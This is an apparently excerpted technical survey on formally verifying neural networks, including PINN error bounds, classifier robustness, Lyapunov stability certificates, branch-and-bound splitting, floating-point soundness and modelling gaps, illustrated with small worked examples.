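Any single component of this vector is a lower bound on the error's length. In the system with 96 variables, the largest component gives $7.9\cdot10^{-9}$, about two thirds of the true error of $1.2\cdot10^{-8}$. But the formula is exact, so evaluating all 96 components gives the whole error, which can be added to the network's output to correct it. Nonlinear equations have no such formula, and Huseynov and colleagues leave the nonlinear case open for networks with exact initial conditions.

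Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, compute upper and lower bounds on the error for elliptic and parabolic partial differential equations. They transfer the residual from a complicated domain to a simpler one, where fast classical solvers can measure it in the norm that matches the equation. Measured in that norm, the residual bounds the error from above and below, but checking the neural solver this way requires running a classical one.

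## How these targets differ from classification robustness

Much of the software behind these certificates was first written to check image classifiers. In 2013 researchers showed that a tiny change to an image can change the label a classifier assigns, and later verification methods could rule this out for a particular image. The Lyapunov and PINN certificates use the same methods to prove a different kind of claim.

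### The robustness of one prediction

A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each label $k$ and predicts the label with the highest score. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define robustness around an input $a$ with correct label $y$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. The classifier is robust at $a$ if

$$f_y(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } j \ne y \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \max_i|x_i - a_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

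The allowed inputs form a box with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. The literature calls this box a ball because it contains every point within distance $\varepsilon$ of its center, where distance is the largest change in any coordinate. A sound verifier certifies robustness by proving the inequality over the whole ball.

Take two inputs, two labels and the linear scores

$$f_A = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_B = x_1 + 3x_2.$$

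At $a = (1, 0.2)$ the scores are 2.2 and 1.6, so the classifier predicts A, which we assume is correct. The margin is $f_A - f_B = x_1 - 2x_2$, which is 0.6 at $a$. Changing each input by up to $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by at most $3\varepsilon$, so the prediction is robust for every radius $\varepsilon$ below 0.2. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the smallest margin is 0.3, at $(0.9, 0.3)$.

Bounding the two scores separately gives a looser bound on the margin. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $f_A$ is at least 1.9 and $f_B$ is at most 2.0, so the margin $f_A - f_B$ is only guaranteed to be at least $-0.1$, which doesn't prove that $f_A$ stays above $f_B$. This is the dependency problem again, since the two extremes occur at different inputs. $f_A$ is lowest at $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $f_B$ is highest at $(1.1, 0.3)$. Bunel and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a final layer that subtracts the scores,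 so the verifier bounds the margin directly.

### What a robustness score reports

Each such proof covers one input, so researchers usually attempt one for every input in a test set and count the successes. *TorchLean* does this for a linear classifier of 8-by-8 images of handwritten digits. The classifier is correct on 349 of 360 test images (97 percent). At radius 0.02, the checker certifies 318 of the 360 (88 percent) and takes about 0.03 milliseconds per image.

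The certificate concerns the label the classifier predicts, correct or not. A classifier that answered "3" for every image would pass at every radius. Since 11 predictions are wrong, between 307 and 318 images are both correctly classified and certified, and only those would count under Bunel and colleagues' definition.

The count of 318 is also only a lower bound on the number of robust predictions. The check relies on a theorem that bounds each score separately, as in the failed attempt above, so some of the other 42 predictions may be robust too. An exact formula would determine which predictions are robust for a linear classifier, but for deeper networks the count can depend heavily on the verifier. On 30 benchmark properties of networks that classify handwritten digits, TorchLean's interval arithmetic proved none and its linear relaxations proved 6. An external run of α-CROWN, which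 tunes the slopes of the relaxations, reported 13.

For new images, the score is a statistical estimate. If the 360 images are a random sample, the checker would certify roughly 85 to 92 percent of similar images (a 95 percent confidence interval). The proof covers infinitely many inputs inside each ball, but extending the result to other images still relies on sampling. To learn about a particular new image, a user has to run the verifier on it. The predicted label is then the only one available, so it makes sense to certify that label.

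### Three claims side by side

| | Classifier robustness | Lyapunov decrease | PINN residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | A small ball around each test input | A whole region around the equilibrium | The whole domain of the equation |
| Function to bound | The margin between two scores, linear in the network's outputs | A nonlinear formula containing $V$, the controller and the dynamics | A formula containing the network and its derivatives, often nonlinear |
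| Standard of correctness | A given label | A model of the system | A differential equation |
| Slack | The margin | None at the equilibrium | Set by a tolerance that someone chooses |
| Result | A score over test inputs | One verdict for the region | One verdict for the domain |

Classification robustness claims cover small regions around labelled examples, largely because the correct answer is known only at those examples. Nobody has a formula for which images show a 7, so the claims assume that a small change to an image leaves its correct label unchanged. Lyapunov decrease and PDE residuals are defined by equations, such as a pendulum model or the Burgers equation, that can be evaluated at any point, so claims about them can cover the whole domain.

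The difference in coverage is very large. For 64 pixel values between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.02 fills at most a fraction $0.04^{64}$ of the input space, or about $3\cdot10^{-90}$. Covering the whole space with such balls would be pointless anyway, because most inputs are noise that shows no digit.

Label stability cannot hold everywhere unless the classifier always gives the same answer. The scores are continuous, so if the classifier predicts A in one place and B in another, the top scores must tie somewhere in between. In the example they tie at $(0.4, 0.2)$. A global version of robustness therefore has to limit something else, such as how far the scores can move when the input moves slightly. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses branch-and-bound for a global specification and bounds relations between outputs instead of single outputs.

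The three claims also differ in how they can be weakened to make certification easier. If the predicted class scores strictly higher than every other class at $a$, the margin is positive throughout some ball around $a$, so the robustness claim holds once the radius is small enough. Similarly, a PINN residual bound holds once the tolerance is large enough. For a Lyapunov function, lowering the level $\rho$ can exclude violations far from the equilibrium, but the equilibrium stays in the region and still needs the special treatment described earlier.

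### Splitting neurons or splitting the input box

Branch-and-bound can split either the input box or the ranges of individual neurons, and which works better usually depends on the number of inputs. Kaulen and colleagues list 6 inputs for the Lyapunov benchmark in the 2025 verification competition, 3,072 for a standard image benchmark and about 150,000 for the largest image classifier. Halving every side of the box once gives 64 pieces for the Lyapunov benchmark and more than $10^{924}$ for the standard image benchmark. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for applications such as image classification.

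A toy network from Bunel and colleagues, extended here from two inputs to $n$, makes the contrast concrete. Let $s = x_1 + \dots + x_n$ with each $x_i$ in $[-1,1]$, and let

$$y = -\max(0, s) - \max(0, -s).$$

Here $y = -|s|$, so $y$ is never below $-n$. On the full box each ReLU can reach $n$, so interval arithmetic gives only $y \ge -2n$. Halving one side of the box raises this bound by 1, so proving $y > -(n+1)$ requires halving all $n$ sides. That produces $2^n$ boxes, which is 4 for two inputs and $1.8\cdot10^{19}$ for 64.

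Splitting a neuron takes two cases for any $n$. If $s \ge 0$, the second ReLU is zero and $y = -s \ge -n$. The case $s \le 0$ is the mirror image. (Linear relaxations happen to prove this toy claim with no splitting at all.)

The program must, however, also apply the assumption $s \ge 0$ to the second neuron. Ordinary bound propagation computes each neuron's range from the input box, so it would still allow $-s$ to be as large as $n$. β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles such splits, adds a multiple of the assumed inequality to the bound and tunes the multiplier. Splitting an input doesn't require this step, because the smaller box tightens the range of every neuron that depends on that input.

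Neuron splitting also works better on small balls because the verifier starts with far fewer undecided neurons than it does on a large region. Suppose a first-layer neuron has input 0.5 at the centre of the ball, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 10. In a ball of radius 0.02, its input changes by at most 0.2, so the neuron stays on and needs no splitting. In a box that extends 1 in every direction, its input can change by as much as 10, so the neuron may switch off.

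The activation function also affects whether to split inputs or neurons. According to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), input splitting works with any activation, whereas splitting tanh or sigmoid neurons can tighten bounds but cannot make verification complete. Tanh stays curved on every piece, unlike a ReLU, which becomes linear after one split. PINNs need smooth activations, and the dynamics in a Lyapunov condition often contain sines and products that are not part of any neuron. Because both targets also have few inputs and a large region to verify, splitting the input box is the natural default.

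Some tools use both approaches. Kaulen and colleagues describe two competition tools, PyRAT, which splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and CORA, which splits both at once. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a program for reachability analysis of neural-controlled systems that can split neurons, the initial state, or the state at any later time step. In a test limited to 96 pieces, splitting later states as well as the initial one reduced the volume of the final enclosure by a factor of 1.4 for a wheeled vehicle and 1.7 for an attitude-control problem. The runs took 25 and 15 percent longer, respectively.

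### What carries over unchanged

Most of the verification method doesn't depend on the target. The bounding rules for weights, sums and activation functions are the same, as are CROWN's backward pass, the gradient search for counterexamples and the basic branch-and-bound loop. For PINNs, Eiras and colleagues had to add rules only for the derivatives and for the equation that combines them. Li and colleagues write that switching from a Lyapunov condition to another property in α,β-CROWN usually means changing a few lines of code.

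The methods for encoding logical combinations of conditions also apply to these targets. Robustness requires the correct label to score higher than *every* other label, so the smallest margin must be positive. The Lyapunov condition on a sublevel set requires that $V$ either decreases *or* is already above the level, so the larger of the two corresponding margins must be positive. Bunel and colleagues encode "and" as extra layers that compute a minimum, and "or" as extra layers that compute a maximum.

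The competition's property language cannot express a sine, although the verifiers can handle one. A power-grid benchmark works around this by building the physical constraints into the network, so the property to prove is again a simple inequality on the outputs.

### What a proof, a violation and an inconclusive result mean

A robustness certificate proves that changing each coordinate of one input by at most $\varepsilon$ does not change its label. Rotating an image slightly can change some pixels by much more than $\varepsilon$, and the certificate does not cover such changes. If all its premises hold, a Lyapunov certificate covers every trajectory of the model that starts in the certified set. A residual certificate covers every point of the domain, but it bounds the error in the solution only when combined with a stability constant for the equation.

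The three properties differ more in what a counterexample means than in how they are proved. A robustness violation is an input on which the classifier changes its answer. A residual violation is a point where the network misses the equation by more than the tolerance, although its solution may still be accurate there. A Lyapunov violation shows that $V$ fails the decrease condition, but the controller may still stabilize the system. For example, the earlier system $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 3x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2$ is stable, as $V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$ proves, but choosing $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ gives $\dot V = 2$ at $(1,1)$.

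In all three cases, an inconclusive result neither proves nor disproves the claim. Akinwande and colleagues make the same point about reachability, where an enclosure that touches an unsafe state doesn't prove that the system can reach that state. The competition scores inconclusive and wrong answers differently, giving 0 points for "unknown" and deducting 150 for an incorrect answer.

The practical effect of one inconclusive piece varies, though. In a robustness study, it removes one input from the count, and the proofs for the other inputs remain valid. In a PINN, the residual bounds on the other boxes also remain valid, and even the unresolved box has a bound, though it exceeds the tolerance. But an error that arises in that box may spread to the rest of the solution.

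A single unresolved box inside a sublevel set can invalidate a stability proof, because trajectories from anywhere in the set might pass through the box and $V$ might rise there. Verifying 99.9 percent of the set therefore doesn't certify 99.9 percent of the starting states. The usual fallback is to use a lower level whose sublevel set avoids the box, if there is one.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

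Li and colleagues write their targets as $F(x) > 0$ on a box, and Bunel and colleagues reduce robustness to the same form. The three problems may therefore differ only in the number of inputs, the size of the box and the complexity of $F$.

The ACAS Xu networks are a good test because they are classifiers with properties that apply over large regions. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark has 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft's state, and five output scores, the lowest of which determines the advice. Ten properties, some of them checked on all 45 networks, make 186 verification tasks. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some tasks never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per task.

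Consider a rule that such a network should obey: when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, never advise that the way is clear. Some other score must then be lower than the score for "clear", so

$$F(x) = \max_{j \ne \text{clear}}\big(f_{\text{clear}}(x) - f_j(x)\big) > 0$$

must hold for every such situation. The advice may change from a left turn to a right turn within the region. Their two scores tie where it changes, but $F$ can stay positive because both are below the score for "clear". The rule can therefore hold over a large region, where label stability would fail.

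This claim shares features with both sides of the comparison table. Like robustness, it concerns margins between a classifier's scores, and $F$ need not be zero at a known point. Like the other two targets, it has few inputs, covers a whole region with a single verdict, and is checked against a written rule rather than a label. It also suits input splitting, which Bunel and colleagues found highly effective on small problems with few inputs. So the columns of the table describe typical combinations, and verifying a classifier doesn't always involve small balls and neuron splitting.

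The objection is therefore right about the computation. A verifier that receives $F$ and a box does not use information about the field they came from. The difficulty of verification depends on the number of inputs, the size of the region, the formula and the slack.

The objection fails because proving $F > 0$ does not always prove the desired conclusion. For robustness, the collision rule and a PINN's residual bound, the inequality is the whole claim. Convergence is a claim about infinitely many future states, and deriving it from an inequality at individual states also requires an invariant set and a theorem. TorchLean's robustness theorem needs only bounds on the scores, while its Lyapunov theorem gives stability "under the chosen Lyapunov criterion", which has to supply the remaining premises.

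The same limit applies to proving that the collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart. Following a network's advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. A proof that the network never gives one kind of bad advice doesn't cover the resulting sequence of inputs and advice. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would require a model of how both aircraft move, and either a reachability analysis or an invariant set of safe states.

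## What a soundness claim covers: arithmetic, exported models and the physical system

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function. The machine runs a program that approximates this function, and the program steers a physical system that obeys the model's equations only roughly. Four gaps can therefore open between a proof and a running system. The loop $\dot x = x + u$ with $u = -k\tanh x$ is enough to show all of them. For both $k = 2$ and $k = 1.32$, $V = x^2/2$ falls at every nonzero state of $[-1,1]$, but each of the following changes breaks the conclusion:

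- Computers round numbers. With $k = 1.32$, the control signal at $x = 1$ is $-1.0053$. If the controller stores it in eight bits, in steps of $1/64$, it becomes exactly $-1$. Then $\dot x = 0$, and the state stays at 1.
- The verified model may differ from the deployed program. Suppose $k = 2$ and the controller's code has an "if" statement that limits the signal to 0.95 in size. An export tool that records a single run at $x = 0.5$ never triggers the limit, because the signal there is $-0.924$. The exported model therefore has no limit and passes verification, while the real program lets the state grow from $x = 1$.
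- The model may differ from the physical system. If the true system is $\dot x = 1.6x + u$, then with $k = 2$ the velocity at $x = 1$ is $+0.077$, away from the origin.
- A digital controller acts only at intervals. If it measures the state every 1.2 time units and holds its signal in between, small deviations grow, and with $k = 2$ the state ends up jumping between about 0.475 and $-0.475$ at successive measurements.

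### Directed rounding

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It cannot store $1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004$, and the nearest number it can store is 1.00. A verifier that rounded to the nearest number would put both ends of its enclosure at 1.00 and miss the true value. Directed rounding rounds the lower end down to 1.00 and the upper end up to 1.01, so the enclosure contains 1.004.

The rounding mode can determine whether a verifier accepts a false claim. With three significant digits, rounding to nearest evaluates $1 + 0.004 - 1$ as 0, so the verifier would accept the false claim $1 + 0.004 - 1 \le 0$. Directed rounding gives an upper bound of 0.01, so the verifier correctly does not accept it.

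The IEEE 754 floating-point standard specifies how to round sums, products, quotients and square roots. It largely leaves functions such as tanh to software libraries, as *TorchLean* points out. A sound verifier for tanh networks must therefore either use a library with guaranteed error bounds for these functions or add its own margin for their error.

### Sound for the exact network, unsound for the deployed one

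Directed rounding guarantees that an enclosure contains the exact value of a formula. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls this "theoretical soundness" and reserves "practical soundness" for enclosures that contain every output the deployed program can produce.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms, so an interval computed in one order may not contain the result a program computes in another. Take $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ in single precision, a 32-bit format that cannot represent $2^{24}+1$. From left to right every step is exact, so interval arithmetic gives $[2,2]$ even with directed rounding. A program that starts with $2^{24}$ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0. On real hardware the order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it can vary between runs.

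*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that if operations can run in any order, interval arithmetic that follows one order can miss an output that another order produces. Zonotopes and CROWN have the same problem, because on a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very close to it. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, because the deployed program would still round.

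To test real verifiers, the researchers planted neurons in a digit classifier. These neurons respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic and change the network's answers. On one graphics processor, one such network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11 percent when it processed them one at a time. The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including three versions of β-CROWN, on four such networks. Every configuration missed the planted behaviour in at least two of the four networks, and six missed it in three.

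The researchers built these networks to fail, and an attacker would need access to the model and some knowledge of the deployment hardware. Rounding usually changes the output of a normally trained network very little. But a sound verifier is supposed to cover unusual networks too, and an outside supplier may have trained the network under test.

The researchers note that bound propagation is sound again if the deployed program always uses the same known order of operations, precision and rounding, and the verifier follows them exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as a promising alternative.

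A standard result from numerical analysis offers another route when the precision is known but the order isn't. In single precision with rounding to nearest, adding $n$ numbers in any order gives an error of at most

$$(n-1)\,2^{-24}\sum_i|x_i|,$$

barring overflow. For the sum above this is about 6, so the widened enclosure is roughly $[-4, 8]$, which contains the deployed result of 0. For a neuron that adds 100 terms with absolute values totalling 10, the allowance is only 0.00006. (Rounding in the products adds a little more.) Widening every sum in this way would make a verifier inconclusive on the rigged networks, which is the right outcome, and would rarely matter for ordinary ones.

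### When the Lyapunov margin is thin

In a control loop, only the controller has to run on the machine. $V$ appears only in the proof, so rounding in $V$ matters only during verification. Rounding in the controller adds an error $e$ to the control signal, which changes $\dot V$ by $xe$ in the example.

With $k = 2$, the decrease condition on $[0.5,1]$ holds despite any error smaller than 0.42, which is millions of times larger than a single-precision rounding error. With $k = 1.32$, it tolerates only errors below 0.0053. That limit is still tens of thousands of times larger than a single-precision rounding error, but it is smaller than the eight-bit controller's possible error of 0.0078. Rounding in the controller is therefore mostly a concern for heavily compressed networks with small margins.

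Thin margins cause more trouble inside the verifier. With $k = 2$ and steps of 0.1, $V$ drops by about $0.095x^2$ per step near the origin, or about $10^{-7}$ at $x = 0.001$. If a neural $V$ is computed from network outputs slightly above 1, the final rounding to single precision can alone put each output off by $6\cdot10^{-8}$, so the error in the difference of two outputs can exceed the drop. A verifier that rounds outwards would be inconclusive at such states, and one that doesn't might certify a false claim.

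The verifier's arithmetic also deserves attention in the planar quadrotor's invariance proof, because the proof covers a thin band of $V$ values that contains only about 670 single-precision numbers.

The tolerance of $10^{-6}$ in the example code by Li and colleagues loosens the test, so it doesn't protect against rounding. A rounding allowance would have to make the test stricter.

### One graph and a small checker

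*TorchLean* cites these floating-point results as part of its motivation, but it mainly targets the gap between the verified model and the program. It works inside Lean, a proof assistant, which checks formal proofs using a small trusted core. The user defines a network once, and the framework turns the definition into a computation graph in which every operation has a precise mathematical meaning. Training, differentiation and bound propagation can all use this graph, and its numbers can be exact reals, 32-bit floats, intervals or affine forms.

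In the usual workflow, one program exports the network to an exchange format and another reads it. Each conversion can change the function. It might drop an "if" statement, or add a bias along the wrong axis of an array and still produce plausible numbers. A proof about the resulting graph would then be valid, but for the wrong network. TorchLean makes an array's shape part of its type, so Lean rejects many mistakes like the misplaced bias before the program runs.

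Searching for tight bounds inside Lean would be slow, so the framework can leave the search to outside solvers such as α,β-CROWN, whose output it treats as untrusted. The solver writes a file with its bounds for every node of the graph, and a small checker in Lean recomputes each bound from the bounds on that node's inputs.

Suppose the file gives $[0.5, 1]$ for $x$ and $[0.46, 0.77]$ for $\tanh x$. The checker computes $[0.462, 0.762]$, which lies inside the claimed range, so the claim is sound. A claim of $[0.5, 0.77]$ would fail because it leaves out values that $\tanh x$ can take. If the solver split the region, the checker must also confirm that the pieces cover the whole region. A solver bug can therefore cause the checker to reject a file, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

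Lean's core provides no direct way to reason about a processor's floating-point operations, so *TorchLean* defines single-precision arithmetic bit by bit within Lean. It proves that, as long as no result overflows, each basic operation returns the exact result rounded to single precision. Theorems about this arithmetic apply to a real processor only under the explicit assumption that the processor matches the definition.

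That assumption can fail, for example if a compiler reorders or merges operations or a library computes tanh differently. The proof also doesn't cover GPU code. Some of the framework's checks, including those on the 30 benchmark properties of digit classifiers, rely on ordinary hardware arithmetic. TorchLean therefore narrows the gap between the proof and the code that runs, and states which assumptions remain.

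### The controller and PINN experiments

The controller experiment in *TorchLean* follows the two-stage training of Li and colleagues. *TorchLean* kept the first-stage weights fixed and ran a minimal second stage, with ten candidate states and one gradient step. This second stage took 1,212 seconds under TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic and 0.015 seconds in Python, so it makes more sense to train in Python and use Lean only to check the result.

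The search ended with a positive violation loss at nine of ten candidates in Python and seven of ten in TorchLean. A positive loss indicates a violation, so this brief run provides no evidence that the controller and $V$ were ready for a proof. With so few candidates, we can infer little about the effect of the arithmetic from the difference between nine and seven.

TorchLean also computed an upper bound of 0.1869 on the loss over a small box. This bound doesn't prove that $V$ decreases, because the true loss might be zero throughout the box or might reach 0.18 somewhere in it. Proving decrease, even just within this box, would require an upper bound of zero on the loss or a negative upper bound on $\dot V$ itself.

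For the PINN example, the researchers trained a network on a Burgers-type equation in Python, loaded its weights into Lean and bounded the residual there. The paper describes the residual as certified "at verification points", but its general theorem requires enclosures over the whole domain. The bounds hold over the whole domain only if the boxes used to compute them cover it. Twenty boxes of width 0.02, for instance, cover only a fifth of $[-1,1]$, and a narrow spike like the one in the diffusion-sorption network could lie in the uncovered part.

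### Disturbances and model error as extra inputs

A proof can cover a whole range of physical systems if the verifier treats whatever is uncertain as an extra input with known limits. Suppose the true system is $\dot x = ax + u$, where $a$ is somewhere between 1 and 1.4, and $k = 2$. The verifier then has to bound

$$\dot V = ax^2 - 2x\tanh x$$

over a box in $x$ and $a$ together. For $x$ in $[0.5,1]$, the secant bound on tanh gives $\dot V \le -0.06$ for every such $a$. This rules out a failure like the one at $a = 1.6$, provided that the limits on $a$ are right.

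Li and colleagues give a theorem for disturbances that change at every step. Let the next state be $g(x,w)$, where the disturbance $w$ lies in a box. A function $\psi$ measures the size of the disturbance, and $\psi(w) \le \nu$ at every step. Suppose that for every allowed $w$ and every $x$ in the box $B$ with $V(x) \le \rho$,

$$V(g(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) + \psi(w) \quad\text{and}\quad g(x,w) \in B.$$

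If $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, a trajectory that starts in the part of $B$ where $V \le \rho$ never leaves it under any sequence of disturbances. The proof uses the same induction as for a small fixed addition to $V$. To check the condition on a box, the verifier adds two alternatives, "or $V(x) > \rho$" and "or $\psi(w) > \nu$".

For example, let $g(x,w) = 0.9x + w$ on $[-1,1]$ with $|w| \le 0.05$ and $V = x^2$. The inequality holds with $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\psi(w) = 10w^2$, because

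$$0.9x^2 + 10w^2 - (0.9x+w)^2 = (0.3x-3w)^2 \ge 0.$$

Here $\nu = 0.025$, so $\nu/\kappa = 0.25$ and the interval $|x| \le 0.5$ is invariant. This bound is tight because a constant push of 0.05 can hold the state at 0.5 forever.

A disturbance of fixed size rules out convergence to the equilibrium, but one that shrinks as the state approaches the equilibrium may not. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows the maximum disturbance to depend on the state. In the continuous-time example with $k = 2$, $\dot V \le -0.523x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ without disturbances. If a disturbance changes $\dot x$ by up to $0.3|x|$, then $\dot V \le -0.223x^2$, and the state still converges to the origin. If the maximum is instead a constant 0.05, the resulting bound on $\dot V$ proves decrease only for $|x|$ above about 0.096. According to the paper, requiring decrease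 under every disturbance makes both training and verification much harder.

One disturbance bound can cover several sources of error. *Model predictive control* computes each control signal by solving an optimisation problem, and a neural network can imitate it with much less computation. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) adds the effect of the network's imitation error to the noise acting on the state and treats the total as one disturbance. If the original controller tolerates disturbances of that size, its guarantees also hold for the network. A bound on rounding error could be added to the same total.

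PINNs have a model gap too, because the equation is a model. In the Burgers problem, the viscous term $\nu\hat u_{xx}$ reaches about 60 at the steep front. If the fluid's true viscosity differs from the assumed value by 1 percent, the residual of the true equation there can differ by about 0.6, nearly twice the certified bound of 0.32. A verifier could treat the viscosity as an input with a range, but no single network can satisfy the equation closely for every value in a wide range.

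### Dynamics learned from data

When engineers learn the dynamics from measurements, the proof depends on their assumptions about the data. The pendulum proof by Hu and colleagues covers every model that fits the measurements to within an assumed error limit and combines only four terms: the angle, the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. No combination of these terms gives dry friction in the pivot, which opposes motion with a roughly constant force. The proof therefore doesn't cover a pendulum with dry friction, which could come to rest slightly off the vertical.

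They also treat errors in the training data as the only source of uncertainty, arguing that data collection is the only step that involves the physical system. That is true of the design process, but sensor noise and gusts of wind also affect the controller once it is running. The decrease condition needs further terms to cover them. New measurements can show that the list or the error limit is wrong, but no finite number of them can prove both right.

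A neural model of the dynamics needs the same caution. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines known equations with a network that represents what the equations leave out. It uses intervals to find sets where, from any starting state in the set, some allowed control signal can always keep the state inside. The guarantee holds for the combined model. Extending it to the real system requires a bound on the remaining model error throughout the set, so that the proof can treat the error as a disturbance. A low average error on test data doesn't provide this bound.

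### Sampled time

The direct way to cover a digital controller is to verify the loop it actually produces. If the controller in the example holds its signal for a time $h$, the next measured state is exactly

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + (e^h-1)(x_n - k\tanh x_n).$$

Near the origin, deviations shrink only if $e^h < (k+1)/(k-1)$. For $k = 2$, this allows $h$ up to about 1.10. Training on loose interval bounds earlier required $k = 4.33$, for which $h$ must stay below 0.47. Loose enclosures can therefore lead to a controller that needs more frequent measurements.

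Most systems have no exact formula for the next state, so engineers use a numerical approximation. With $k = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the Euler step $x + 0.1(x - 2\tanh x)$ differs from the exact step by at most $0.0052|x|$ on $[-1,1]$. The verifier can treat this error as a disturbance. The Euler step shrinks $|x|$ by at least 5.2 percent, so the exact step shrinks it by at least 4.7 percent, and the sampled loop converges.

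A discrete-time proof covers only the times when the state is measured, and the state may leave the certified set between them. If a safety limit has to hold at all times, the verifier must also enclose the state's trajectory between measurements, for example by treating the time since the last measurement as an extra input.
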